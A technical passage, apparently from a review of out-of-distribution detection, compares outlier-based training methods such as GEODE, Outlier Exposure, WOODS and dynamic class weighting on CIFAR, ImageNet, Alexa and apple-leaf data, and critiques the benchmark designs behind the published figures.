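GEODE, the method Abrahao built on this idea, needs no outliers. It makes them by shuffling features between known images. Suppose a cat, a dog and a horse have the features (6, 0, 1), (1, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 7). Taking the first number from the cat, the second from the dog and the third from the horse gives (6, 5, 7), a combination that fits none of them. The loss then pushes the length of this vector towards a target:

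$$t=s^2\,\alpha\,r,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{ood}}=\big(\lVert h\rVert-t\big)^2$$

Here h is the shuffled vector, s is its cosine with the nearest class average, r is the average length for known images, and α is 0.2. If we treat the three animals' vectors as the class averages, s is 0.73 and r is 6.1, so the target length is about 0.6, compared with 10.5 for the shuffled vector. Short features produce small logits and therefore fairly even class probabilities. Abrahao avoids a target of zero for every outlier because some detectors measure the distance to the nearest training features, and collapsing all outliers to one point would disturb those distances.

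GEODE raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 90.3% with MSP and from 87.6% to 92.3% with energy. That is better than VOS or NPOS but below OE. On 200 ImageNet classes, GEODE did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier. It also did not help in a test with a vision transformer, whose last layers even out the lengths that GEODE relies on.

These results also only weakly support the theory behind the method. The real outliers had features about 83% as long as those of known images, whereas GEODE's target is never above 20% and is about 0.2% for a typical shuffled vector, which has a cosine near 0.1. GEODE may work because short features are a useful sign of an unknown input, but that would not explain why OE works. The safest reading is that close outliers are an efficient choice for detecting near-OOD inputs, and that variety still matters for detecting other OOD inputs.

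### How an outlier set goes wrong

Large collections of outliers often contain images of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it, and Wang and colleagues removed images whose labels matched a known class. Suppose such images are left in, so that dogs make up a tenth of both the known images and the outliers, and training weights the two sets equally. A dog is then equally likely to come from either set, so a perfectly fitted detector head gives it a 50% chance of being known. With ten classes, the confidence loss would lead to a probability of 55% for "dog", even on a clear photograph. The system would reject dogs far more often than other animals, but its average rejection rate might still look acceptable. Developers can find the problem by checking the rejection rate for each class.

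Matching labels does not catch every overlap between the outliers and the classifier's classes. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. A developer who uses CIFAR-100 as outliers has to decide whether a pickup is an unknown vehicle or a truck that the classifier should recognise, because the network will learn to treat pickups the way the training data labels them.

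A second failure is a shortcut, where the network separates the two sets by an irrelevant trace of how they were collected or processed. For example, if the known images were originally 32 by 32 pixels and the outliers are larger photographs shrunk to that size, the shrinking may leave a characteristic smoothness or sharpness. The network can then reach a very low outlier loss without learning anything about objects. Such a detector does very well on held-out outliers from the same source and poorly on those from other sources. One test is to enlarge some known images, shrink them again with the same software, and see whether the detector starts to reject them. The remedy is to process both sets identically before training.

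The third failure is in the evaluation. If the training outliers and the unknown test images come from the same source, the test measures ordinary supervised classification between two familiar kinds of image. It no longer shows how the detector handles something new. The OpenOOD benchmark guards against the crudest version by drawing its outliers from 597 ImageNet categories that do not appear in Tiny ImageNet, one of its test sets. Abrahao's AUROC figures for CIFAR-100 classifiers suggest that separating the categories is not enough:

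| Training | Unknown: CIFAR-10 | Unknown: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| OE with 597 ImageNet categories | 77.4% | 99.9% |
| OE with Places365 scenes | 75.1% | 95.2% |
| GEODE, no outliers | 78.5% | 82.4% |

OE with ImageNet outliers does better than an ordinary classifier on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 images. Its apparent gain of more than nine points, averaged over the two test sets, comes entirely from Tiny ImageNet.

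Abrahao attributes the near-perfect score to the shared ImageNet source, but that can't be the whole explanation, because outliers from Places365, a separate collection of scenes, still gave 95.2%. Places365 and Tiny ImageNet both consist of larger images that have to be shrunk for a CIFAR network, while the CIFAR images are already the right size. The experiment doesn't test whether the network used this difference, but doing so would produce the same pattern. Reporting each test set separately, with at least one from a source unrelated to the outliers, makes such a pattern visible, whereas an average hides it.

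## Setting the loss weights and the false acceptance rate

Once developers have their outliers, they must decide how heavily the outliers count in training and how suspicious an input must look before the system rejects it. A company that runs a voice assistant may start from a limit, for example that the assistant accepts at most 5% of the requests it can't serve. Kim and Kim built their Alexa model around a limit of this kind, a ceiling T on the false acceptance rate (FAR):

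$$\max\ \text{accuracy}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{FAR}\le T$$

Gradient descent can't solve this directly because accuracy and FAR are computed by counting decisions, and a small change in the network's weights usually leaves those counts unchanged. Kim and Kim therefore train on cross-entropy and use the measured FAR only to adjust the loss weight of each group of requests.

### The Alexa model

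The network represents each word by 150 numbers, of which 100 come from a pretrained word vector and 50 from the word's spelling. A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence once in each direction, condenses the words into the 200 numbers that both tasks share. The domain classifier has OOD among its classes, so it has a background class. Next to it is a binary head that predicts only whether the request is in-domain. The loss for one request adds the cross-entropies of the two, with a weight α on the binary head:

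$$\mathcal L_J=\mathcal L_{\text{domain}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{binary}}$$

Kim and Kim tried values of α from 0 to 0.05. The decision rule they describe for the joint model uses only the domain classifier, so the binary head can help only by training the shared layers. The full loss then weights the two groups of requests:

$$\mathcal L=(2-\lambda)\sum_{\text{in-domain}}\mathcal L_J+\lambda\sum_{\text{OOD}}\mathcal L_J$$

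At λ = 1, all requests have equal weight in the loss. At λ = 1.2, an OOD request has a weight of 1.2 and an in-domain request has a weight of 0.8, so the OOD request counts 1.5 times as much.

The λ that produces a given FAR differs between datasets and is not known in advance, so dynamic class weighting searches for it during training. After each epoch, the algorithm measures the FAR on a development set, which is labelled data kept out of training. If the FAR is above the target, the algorithm raises λ by a step γ, and otherwise it lowers λ by γ. The step starts at 0.1 and halves whenever an epoch meets the target after the previous one missed it. λ stays between 0 and 2.

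Here are five invented epochs with a target of 5%. Kim and Kim don't say whether the halving comes before or after the change in λ, so the example assumes the halving comes first.

| Epoch | λ | FAR on development set | Target | γ | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.0% | Missed | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 6.8% | Missed | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 4.6% | Newly met | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 5.3% | Missed | 0.05 | 1.20 |
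| 5 | 1.20 | 4.8% | Newly met | 0.025 | 1.175 |

With the opposite order, λ would have dropped to 1.10 after the third epoch. Either way, λ falls again as soon as the target is met, because extra weight on OOD requests reduces accuracy on the others. The shrinking step keeps λ from oscillating late in training, but it never grows again, so the algorithm reacts slowly if the FAR drifts after many halvings.

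### Results on Alexa requests

Kim and Kim tested the model on two sets of requests from Alexa's logs. The first has 21 domains and 967,000 training requests, of which 255,000 are OOD. The second has 1,500 skills, which are domains built by outside developers, and 753,000 training requests, about half of them OOD. Without a target FAR, the joint model had 91.06% accuracy and a 9.75% FAR on the first set, and 80.65% accuracy and a 3.62% FAR on the second. The table shows accuracy at the strictest FAR targets, using the best α for each row that has a binary head.

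| Model | 21 domains, 5% FAR | 1,500 skills, 1% FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector and classifier | 83.70% | 72.41% |
| Joint, no binary head | 88.27% | 74.10% |
| Joint, with binary head | 88.43% | 74.34% |
| Joint, dynamic weighting, no binary head | 90.26% | 76.74% |
| Joint, dynamic weighting and binary head | 90.38% | 77.32% |

The binary head adds little because the background class already trains the shared layers to recognise OOD requests. The head's largest gain in the table is 0.58 points, and the other three are below 0.25 points. These gains are also the best test-set results from four values of α. With α at 0.05 and no dynamic weighting, the head slightly lowered accuracy on the skills.

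Sharing the layers and adding the background class improved results by 4.6 points on the domains but only 1.7 on the skills. Dynamic weighting improved them by about two points on the domains and nearly three on the skills. The separate system never had dynamic weighting, so the full gap of 6.7 points on the domains includes the effect of dynamic weighting as well as that of joint training.

Some of the gain from dynamic weighting may come from a better decision rule rather than a better network. To bring every model to the target, Kim and Kim also rejected requests whose highest confidence fell below a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives request A 48% for Weather, 47% for Calendar and 5% for OOD, and gives request B 55% for Music and 45% for OOD. A confidence threshold of 50% rejects A and accepts B. But A is almost as likely as B to get a right answer if accepted (48% against 55%),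 with a much lower risk of a false acceptance (5% against 45%). If the FAR has a ceiling, the system gets the most right answers by accepting requests with the highest ratio of these two probabilities first. The ratio is 9.6 for A and 1.2 for B.

With a perfect fit, weighted training produces this order. At λ = 1.2, it multiplies the odds of OOD by 1.5, so OOD becomes more probable than Music for B but stays far less probable than Weather for A. A developer could get the same effect by training once with equal weights and multiplying the OOD probability by 1.5 afterwards. Kim and Kim did not try this, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the rule and how much from changing weights during training. The simpler method is worth testing first because it takes seconds and needs no retraining.

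Kim and Kim set the final confidence threshold on the test set to give the 5% FAR in the table. A deployed system has to fix its threshold beforehand, so its FAR could differ from 5%. Using the test set probably gives only a small advantage here, because the development set has about 17,000 OOD requests for the 21 domains. That is enough to estimate a FAR of 5% to within about 0.3 points if later requests are of the same kind.

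That condition is the bigger problem, because the training outliers came from the same traffic as the test outliers. The experiment therefore measures how well the model recognises familiar kinds of OOD request. The test is realistic for a service whose users keep asking for the same things, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new kind of request. The data are private, so nobody outside Amazon can check. The model also dates from 2018, before pretrained language models such as BERT were in common use, so its accuracies are a poor guide to what a current system would reach.

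### Training on unlabelled inputs from use

Labelling hundreds of thousands of logged requests is expensive. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, showed how to train on such logs without labelling them. Their method, WOODS, uses labelled known inputs together with "wild" data, an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown inputs that a deployed classifier has received. It reverses the roles in the Alexa problem, with limits on the errors on known inputs and as few false acceptances as those limits allow:

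$$\min\ \Pr_{\text{wild}}(\text{accept})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{\text{in}}(\text{reject})\le 5\%,\qquad \mathbb E_{\text{in}}[-\log p(y\mid x)]\le\tau$$

The second limit protects classification. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set τ to twice the loss of the classifier they started from.

It may seem odd to minimise acceptances of wild data when most of it is known. The first limit is what makes this work. If a share π of the wild inputs is unknown, then

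$$\Pr_{\text{wild}}(\text{accept})=(1-\pi)\Pr_{\text{in}}(\text{accept})+\pi\Pr_{\text{out}}(\text{accept})$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 wild inputs are unknown, and two detectors each reject exactly 5% of known inputs. Both then accept 855 of the 900 known inputs. If the first detector accepts 885 inputs in total, 30 of them must be unknown. If the second accepts 865, only 10 are. The totals are enough to show that the second detector is better, even without knowing which inputs are unknown or how many there are.

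The argument assumes that the known part of the wild data looks like the labelled training data. If users start sending blurrier photographs of the same animals, the network can lower its objective by rejecting them, and the limit won't prevent this because it applies to the labelled photographs, which are sharp. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* mentions a later method, SCONE, that adds a margin to protect such inputs.

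For training, Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace the counts with smooth functions of the energy and turn each limit into a penalty whose weight changes, a technique known as the augmented Lagrangian method. If u is the amount by which the loss exceeds its limit, the pressure to reduce it is

$$\max(0,\ v+\beta u)$$

The term v is a running record of past violations, and β weights the current one. Suppose the rejection loss on known inputs is 0.12, so u is 0.07, and training starts with v = 0 and β = 1. The pressure is then 0.07. At the end of the epoch, v rises by a step size times u, which brings it to 0.07 if the step size is 1. Because the violation exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, β also grows, say to 1.5. If the next epoch is no better, the pressure is 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07, or 0.175. Once the loss is below its limit, v falls again. Dynamic class weighting works on the same principle, but its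 λ changes by the same step no matter how far the target is missed.

The limit only loosely controls the share of rejected inputs, because it applies to a smooth loss rather than to the share itself, and the tolerance allows that loss to reach 0.10. A developer who needs to accept 95% of known inputs still has to set the final threshold on held-out data.

In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, 10% of the wild images were unknown and came from the same source as the unknown test images. The average FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS, 18.9% for Outlier Exposure (OE) and 19.7% for energy margins, all trained on the same mixture. OE also lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 71.7%, since it pushed predictions on the known images in the mixture towards uniform. Accuracy with WOODS was 74.8%. A version of WOODS with a separate detector head reached an FPR95 of 7.8%, though Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect it to do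 worse on new kinds of unknown input. Energy already helps separate known from unknown inputs before any training on outliers, whereas a new head has to learn to do so.

They also trained on random web images as the unknown part and tested on five other sources. These are the average FPR95 values on CIFAR-100:

| Share of outliers in the mixture | OE | Energy margins | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 59.1% |
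| 10% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% |

WOODS is clearly better when most of the mixture is known inputs, but it loses this advantage when the outliers are clean. It therefore helps developers cope with unlabelled data but offers little to those who already have clean outliers. With 10% outliers, WOODS's FPR95 was nearly five times as high when the training and test outliers came from different sources as when they shared one. This makes usage logs attractive, because they contain the unknown inputs that users actually send.

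Later work has kept the easier test. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) follows the WOODS set-up exactly, with 10% outliers by default and the same outlier source for training and testing. In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) first try to separate the outliers from the wild data. They compute how each wild input would change the classifier's weights if the classifier were trained on its own prediction for that input, and remove the inputs that pull the median change furthest from the average for known data. They then train a detector with the removed inputs as outliers. Compared with WOODS, Medix lowered the average FPR95 by 1.32 points on CIFAR-100 and by 2.60 points on CIFAR-10.

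Medix's theoretical bound on the share of known inputs removed by mistake is too loose to explain this success. Even with unlimited data, the bound is π/(1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that are unknown. With 900 known and 100 unknown inputs, it allows 11% of the known inputs, or 100, to be removed. The theorem's idealised filter removes only 100 inputs in total, so the bound alone would allow all of them to be known.

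WOODS has also proved hard to train outside the usual benchmarks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used it on about 8,500 labelled photographs of apple leaves, with a mixture of roughly equal numbers of unlabelled leaves and other images. At first, the penalty weight β grew past 20 and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable after three changes: a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.1, a limit of 10% instead of 5% on rejected leaves, and a cap of 5 on β. Even then, the AUROC on photographs of flowers was 76.2%, compared with 82.6% for OE and 95.2% for energy margins, both of which had clean outliers. The evaluation covered only a few settings per method, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But needing so much tuning is a drawback, especially because WOODS is meant for developers who have no labelled outliers to tune on.

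### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

A developer with a working classifier can fine-tune it on outliers or start again with outliers from the first step. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. Their FPR95 counts false alarms on known images:

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Fine-tuned with OE | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| OE from scratch | 4.26% | 6.15% |

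Training from scratch was better on both measures, but fine-tuning gave most of the improvement in detection. It took 10 epochs after the original 100 and started from a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and a low one preserves most of what the classifier has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned in most of their experiments because it needs less time and sometimes less memory.

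*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found the opposite. Training with OE from scratch did not converge reliably on the leaf photographs. Training became stable only when the model was first warmed up on classification alone and then fine-tuned with OE at a low learning rate. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, and a high one combined with a large outlier weight made the classifier give nearly uniform predictions even for leaves. The difference may be due to dataset size, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, about six times as many as the leaf dataset. Fine-tuning is the safer start for a small dataset, but training from scratch is worth trying on a large one if the company can afford it.

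### Loss weight and batch size

Hendrycks and colleagues chose their outlier weights, 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, early in their experiments so that accuracy on known inputs would hardly change. Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained OE networks with five different weights. The table shows accuracy and average FPR95, which here again means the share of unknown images accepted.

| Outlier weight | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
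|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.4% | 14.3% | 77.3% | 52.4% |
| 0.25 | 95.3% | 16.2% | 77.0% | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 16.0% | 77.2% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 15.2% | 77.2% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 33.3% |

The weight hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 a small weight makes detection worse. Nearly all of the difference comes from noise inputs, which should be easy to detect. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 cut FPR95 from 28.6% to zero on uniform noise and from 56.2% to 1.7% on smooth noise, while on CIFAR-10 images it stayed near 83%. A higher weight therefore does not fix poor detection of near-OOD inputs. The difference between weights of 0.5 and 1 is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend 1 as a default, and their accuracy figures show no drawback to that choice.

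The meaning of the weight depends on whether the loss sums or averages over examples, so a developer who copies a weight from a paper needs to check which kind of loss the paper uses. Kim and Kim sum, so the 255,000 OOD requests have about a quarter of the total weight at λ = 1, and collecting more of them would raise that share. Bitterwolf and colleagues average over known inputs and outliers separately. They use twice as many outliers as known images in each batch, which makes the outlier gradient less noisy but leaves its weight the same. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use batches of 128 known and 128 wild images. No experiment here isolates the effect of the batch ratio, so equal batches are a reasonable start, with more outliers if they are very varied and memory allows.

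### Outliers for validation

Developers need some unknown inputs to compare settings, and these should come from a different source than both the training outliers and the final test. Hendrycks and colleagues made validation outliers from known images by averaging two images pixel by pixel, cutting an image into 16 squares and shuffling them, inverting colours, or adding speckled noise. This takes almost no effort and leaves the test data untouched, but a shuffled photograph of a dog is a crude substitute for a photograph of an unknown animal, such as a fox.

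Developers can also use wild data to choose among candidates. They set each candidate's threshold to accept 95% of held-out known inputs, then pick the candidate that accepts the fewest wild inputs. WOODS uses the same arithmetic for training. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that this works with enough data, though they tuned their own experiments on clean outliers. The method ranks candidates well but estimates the FAR poorly. If a tenth of the wild inputs are unknown, a one-point error in the acceptance rate for known inputs shifts the estimated FAR by nine percentage points.

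### When the share of unknown inputs changes

After launch, the share of unknown inputs may differ from the share in training. This doesn't in itself change the FAR, which is measured only on unknown inputs, but it changes how many unknown inputs the detector wrongly accepts and how many known inputs it wrongly rejects. A company with a fixed limit on the FAR can keep its threshold, but one that weighs the harm from the two kinds of error should adjust it.

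Retraining is unnecessary in either case if the score is $p(i\mid x)$, because with a perfect fit the assumed share of unknown inputs does not affect how this score ranks inputs. For a detector trained with equal weights, the correction multiplies the odds that an input is known by (1 − π)/π, where π is now the share of unknown inputs in use. If 5% are unknown, the factor is 19, so a detector output of 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to odds of 4.75, or a probability of 83%. A system that accepts any input more likely to be known than unknown should therefore lower its threshold on the detector output from 50% to 5%. If the share of unknown inputs rises to 20%, the threshold should also rise to 20%. Scores that multiply $p(i\mid x)$ by a class probability need this correction before the multiplication.

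The acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of π without any labels. If a system accepts 95% of known requests and 5% of unknown ones, it accepts 86% of all requests when a tenth are unknown and 77% when a fifth are. However, the estimate assumes that the FAR stays the same, and a new kind of unknown request can change it. If the FAR rises from 5% to 60% while a tenth of requests are unknown, the system accepts 91.5% of all requests. The estimate of π would then fall to about 4%, and the traffic would appear safer.

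The company can detect such a failure only by labelling requests from current traffic. Measuring a FAR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 unknown requests. If 5% of traffic is unknown and the company samples at random, it would have to label about 36,000 requests to find that many.

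## Comparing joint training with post-hoc scores and separate detectors

Joint training takes more work than a post-hoc score, so it is worth using only if the network detects more unknown inputs than a good post-hoc score would and stays about as accurate on known ones. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to measure both detection and accuracy.

### The same networks with and without outliers

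Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, which used OpenImages photographs as outliers. The table breaks down their averages by test set for an ordinary classifier scored by MSP, for Outlier Exposure (OE), and for a detector head scored by $s_2$, the product of the known-input probability and the top class probability. All rows below the first show FPR95.

| | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: OE | CIFAR-10: head | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: OE | CIFAR-100: head |
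|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known images | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Average FPR95 | 53.0% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 67.6% | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 8.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% | 37.3% |
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 78.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Smooth noise | 65.8% | 0% | 0% | 71.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
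| Faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 42.8% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.0% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4% | 54.1% | 58.8% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 82.7% |

Except with energy margins, the accuracies are practically equal. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 95% varies by about 0.2 points by chance. Energy margins lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and nearly four on CIFAR-100, and detected no better than OE, though the short fine-tuning mentioned earlier may explain these results.

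The average improvement on CIFAR-100 is much less useful than it looks. OE lowers FPR95 by an average of 32.5 points over six test sets, but 88% of that comes from classrooms and the two kinds of noise. On the two sets that most resemble the known images, it brings no improvement. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 were both assembled from 80 Million Tiny Images, and on CIFAR-10 images OE raises FPR95 from 80.6% to 84.6%. The detector head used alone accepts 95.3% of them, about as many as a detector that accepted 95% of all images at random.

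An ordinary classifier scored by MSP is also a weak baseline. Bitterwolf and colleagues included one stronger post-hoc method, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class. They applied it to published networks and used OpenImages only to tune its settings. Its average FPR95 was 36.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100, which closed roughly 40% of the gap between MSP and the detector head in both cases. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 images as the unknown inputs, its FPR95 was 85.4%, as poor as OE's.

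### One shared network or two separate ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested training a separate detector on outliers without changing the classifier. The combined scores in the table are $s_3$, which mixes the detector's output with the top class probability, as OE does implicitly.

| Average FPR95 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector alone | 23.5% | 32.5% |
| Shared network, detector head alone | 19.6% | 31.9% |
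| Separate detector and classifier combined | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| Shared network, both outputs combined | 16.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary classifier combined with the shared network's detector head | 16.0% | 33.4% |

Sharing clearly helps on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the shared network does nearly nine points better with the combined score, but the two detectors are almost equal when used alone. The separate detector alone also does slightly better than the shared network's combined score.

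House numbers account for most of this. The separate detector accepted 14.3% of them by itself and 69.4% when combined with the class probabilities. Such a jump is possible when a detector ranks inputs well but gives unknown ones fairly high probabilities. If it gives a house number a 50% chance of being known and the classifier is 90% sure of a class, the combined score is their product, about 45%. An ambiguous known image with a 98% chance of being known and a top class probability of 40% scores only about 39%, so a threshold low enough to accept it also accepts the house number.

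In the last row, the ordinary classifier, which never saw an outlier, works about as well with the shared network's detector head as the shared classifier does. Learning the classes therefore seems to improve the detector, while the detector's effect on the classifier matters less for the combined score. A company that can't change an approved classifier could train a second network on both tasks and use only its detector head, but it would then have to run two networks, which joint training otherwise avoids. The separate system also came last in the Alexa experiments.

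### A wider field of post-hoc scores

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, compares OE with far more alternatives. They trained each network three times, using ResNet-18 for the datasets below, and averaged AUROC over several near-OOD and several far-OOD test sets. KNN (k nearest neighbours) scores an input by its distance to the closest training examples in feature space. ASH removes the smaller features and rescales the rest before computing the energy. Both are post-hoc, so they have the same accuracy as the ordinary classifier. Logit normalisation changes the training but needs no outliers. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and accuracy on known images, as percentages.

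| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 83.3 / 90.1 / 86.4 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 82.4 / 77.3 | 81.6 / 93.2 / 86.4 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 / 95.1 | 78.2 / 80.6 / 77.3 | 82.4 / 93.9 / 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 92.3 / 96.7 / 94.3 | 78.5 / 81.5 / 76.3 | 82.7 / 93.0 / 86.0 |
| OE | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 81.4 / 76.8 | 84.8 / 89.0 / 85.8 |

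OE has the best near-OOD result in every column but lowers accuracy by about half a point. On the CIFAR datasets, that drop is close to the variation between training runs. On the ImageNet classes, it is several times larger than the variation for the ordinary classifier, so it is probably real.

OE does less well on far-OOD images. KNN beats it on CIFAR-100 without any retraining, and on the ImageNet classes OE does worse than plain MSP and almost five points worse than ASH. OE also no longer leads on near-OOD images for the ImageNet classes. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists results from the same benchmark for SCALE, a 2024 method related to ASH that only rescales the features. SCALE reaches 84.8% on near-OOD images, level with OE, and 94.0% on far-OOD images.

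OE also reduces accuracy the least of the benchmark's methods that train on outliers. UDG, which uses clustering to remove known images from a contaminated outlier set, reduced accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 86.4% to 68.1%. The half-point drop with OE therefore can't be used to predict the drop with a different training loss.

Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full thousand ImageNet classes, because they found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test sets and no such method had yet succeeded at that scale. A developer with many classes faces a similar problem, since each added class rules out more images as outliers. The best near-OOD result on the full ImageNet classes, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training recipe that mixes several distorted copies of each image, compared with 78.2% for ASH with ordinary training. AugMix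 also raised classification accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

Joint training can, however, require less computation after deployment than some post-hoc scores. OE can use MSP as its score, which takes almost no extra time per image. Zhang and colleagues found that KNN and ASH could add orders of magnitude more. KNN also has to store features from the training data, which takes memory and may expose private information. A service with heavy traffic might prefer to do the extra computation once, during training.

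### Why the two studies seem to disagree

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, OE appears to hurt near-OOD detection in the first study but raises AUROC by eight points in the second. Separating the test sets resolves most of this contradiction. OpenOOD's near-OOD figure for CIFAR-100 is an average over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When Abrahao ran the two separately, OE reached 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. The studies therefore agree that outliers did not help on CIFAR-10, the one near-OOD test set they share.

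The choice of outliers explains the rest of the difference. OpenOOD's outliers and its Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet, though from different categories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this similarity and conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images. OpenImages has no such connection to any of the near-OOD sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues used.

The choice of measure widens the gap a little, because FPR95 depends on a single confidence threshold, which has to be low on CIFAR-100. The classifier gets nearly a quarter of the known images wrong, often with low confidence, and accepting 95% of known images means accepting most of these. The threshold then also admits unknown images to which the classifier assigns only modest confidence.

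The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), shows how a poor set of outliers can produce misleading results. It concluded that extra data "seems not necessary", and its OE network had a near-OOD AUROC of only 76.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the network's accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary classifier. Its outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes images of CIFAR classes. The benchmark excluded 2,502 such images from the CIFAR-100 test but left them in the training outliers, so OE taught the network to be unsure about some of the classes it was supposed to recognise. With cleaned outliers in version 1.5, OE had a near-OOD AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 76.8% on CIFAR-100. The first version trained each method only once, but a 25-point difference in accuracy is far too large to be noise.

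### What training can do without outliers

Logit normalisation gives uneven results, and DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch is even less dependable. In version 1.5, the branch had a near-OOD AUROC of 89.8% on CIFAR-10 but 71.6% on CIFAR-100, where MSP had 80.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that methods of this kind perform best on small datasets and generally do worse than post-hoc scores on ImageNet.

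A more recent method allows a direct comparison between changing the training and changing only the score. Each logit is a sum of products, one for each feature and its weight. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* observes that a few large products often dominate the sum, so an unknown input can trigger a confident answer by activating just those features. Its remedy is to cap every product. With a cap of 2, contributions of 5, 1 and 1 add up to 4 instead of 7. The cap adjusts itself during training, and the network learns to spread its evidence over more features. The paper also applied the cap at different stages, with these results on CIFAR-100 using the energy score:

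| Where the cap applies | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80.9% | 79.8% | 77.3% |
| Only in use, as a post-hoc change | 79.5% | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Only in training | 81.1% | 81.7% | 77.7% |
| In both | 81.3% | 82.2% | 77.7% |

Applying the cap after training improves results on far-OOD images but worsens the other two measures. Training with the cap improves all three because the network can adapt to it during training. However, the near-OOD gain is only 0.4 points, and on the 200 ImageNet classes it is just 0.02 points (82.50% without the cap and 82.52% with it).

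### Newer tests away from the standard benchmarks

CIFAR benchmarks are a poor guide to performance on a narrow task with a few thousand photographs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, sorted into healthy leaves and four diseases. Its outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the five per-class accuracies, and the last three columns give AUROC.

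| Method | Outliers | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | No | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | No | 93.4% | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Independent yes-or-no output per class | No | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| OE | Yes | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy margins | Yes | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
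| Background class | Yes | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Here the outliers improve detection a lot, and an ordinary classifier rates flowers as more familiar than leaves. Energy margins lower accuracy by about one point but detect much better than OE, the opposite of their results on CIFAR-100. Replacing softmax with independent outputs also helps a lot and requires no outliers, so developers could try it first.

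The background class's near-perfect results need more explanation than the paper gives. The paper leaves this design out of its ranking on the grounds that developers seldom have labelled outliers from the start, but OE and energy margins used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The background-class network was trained differently. It started from general ImageNet weights, saw outliers throughout and used independent outputs, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier and changed it slowly. The comparison therefore can't show that a background class is the better loss, and leaving it out of the ranking understates the performance that the outliers made possible.

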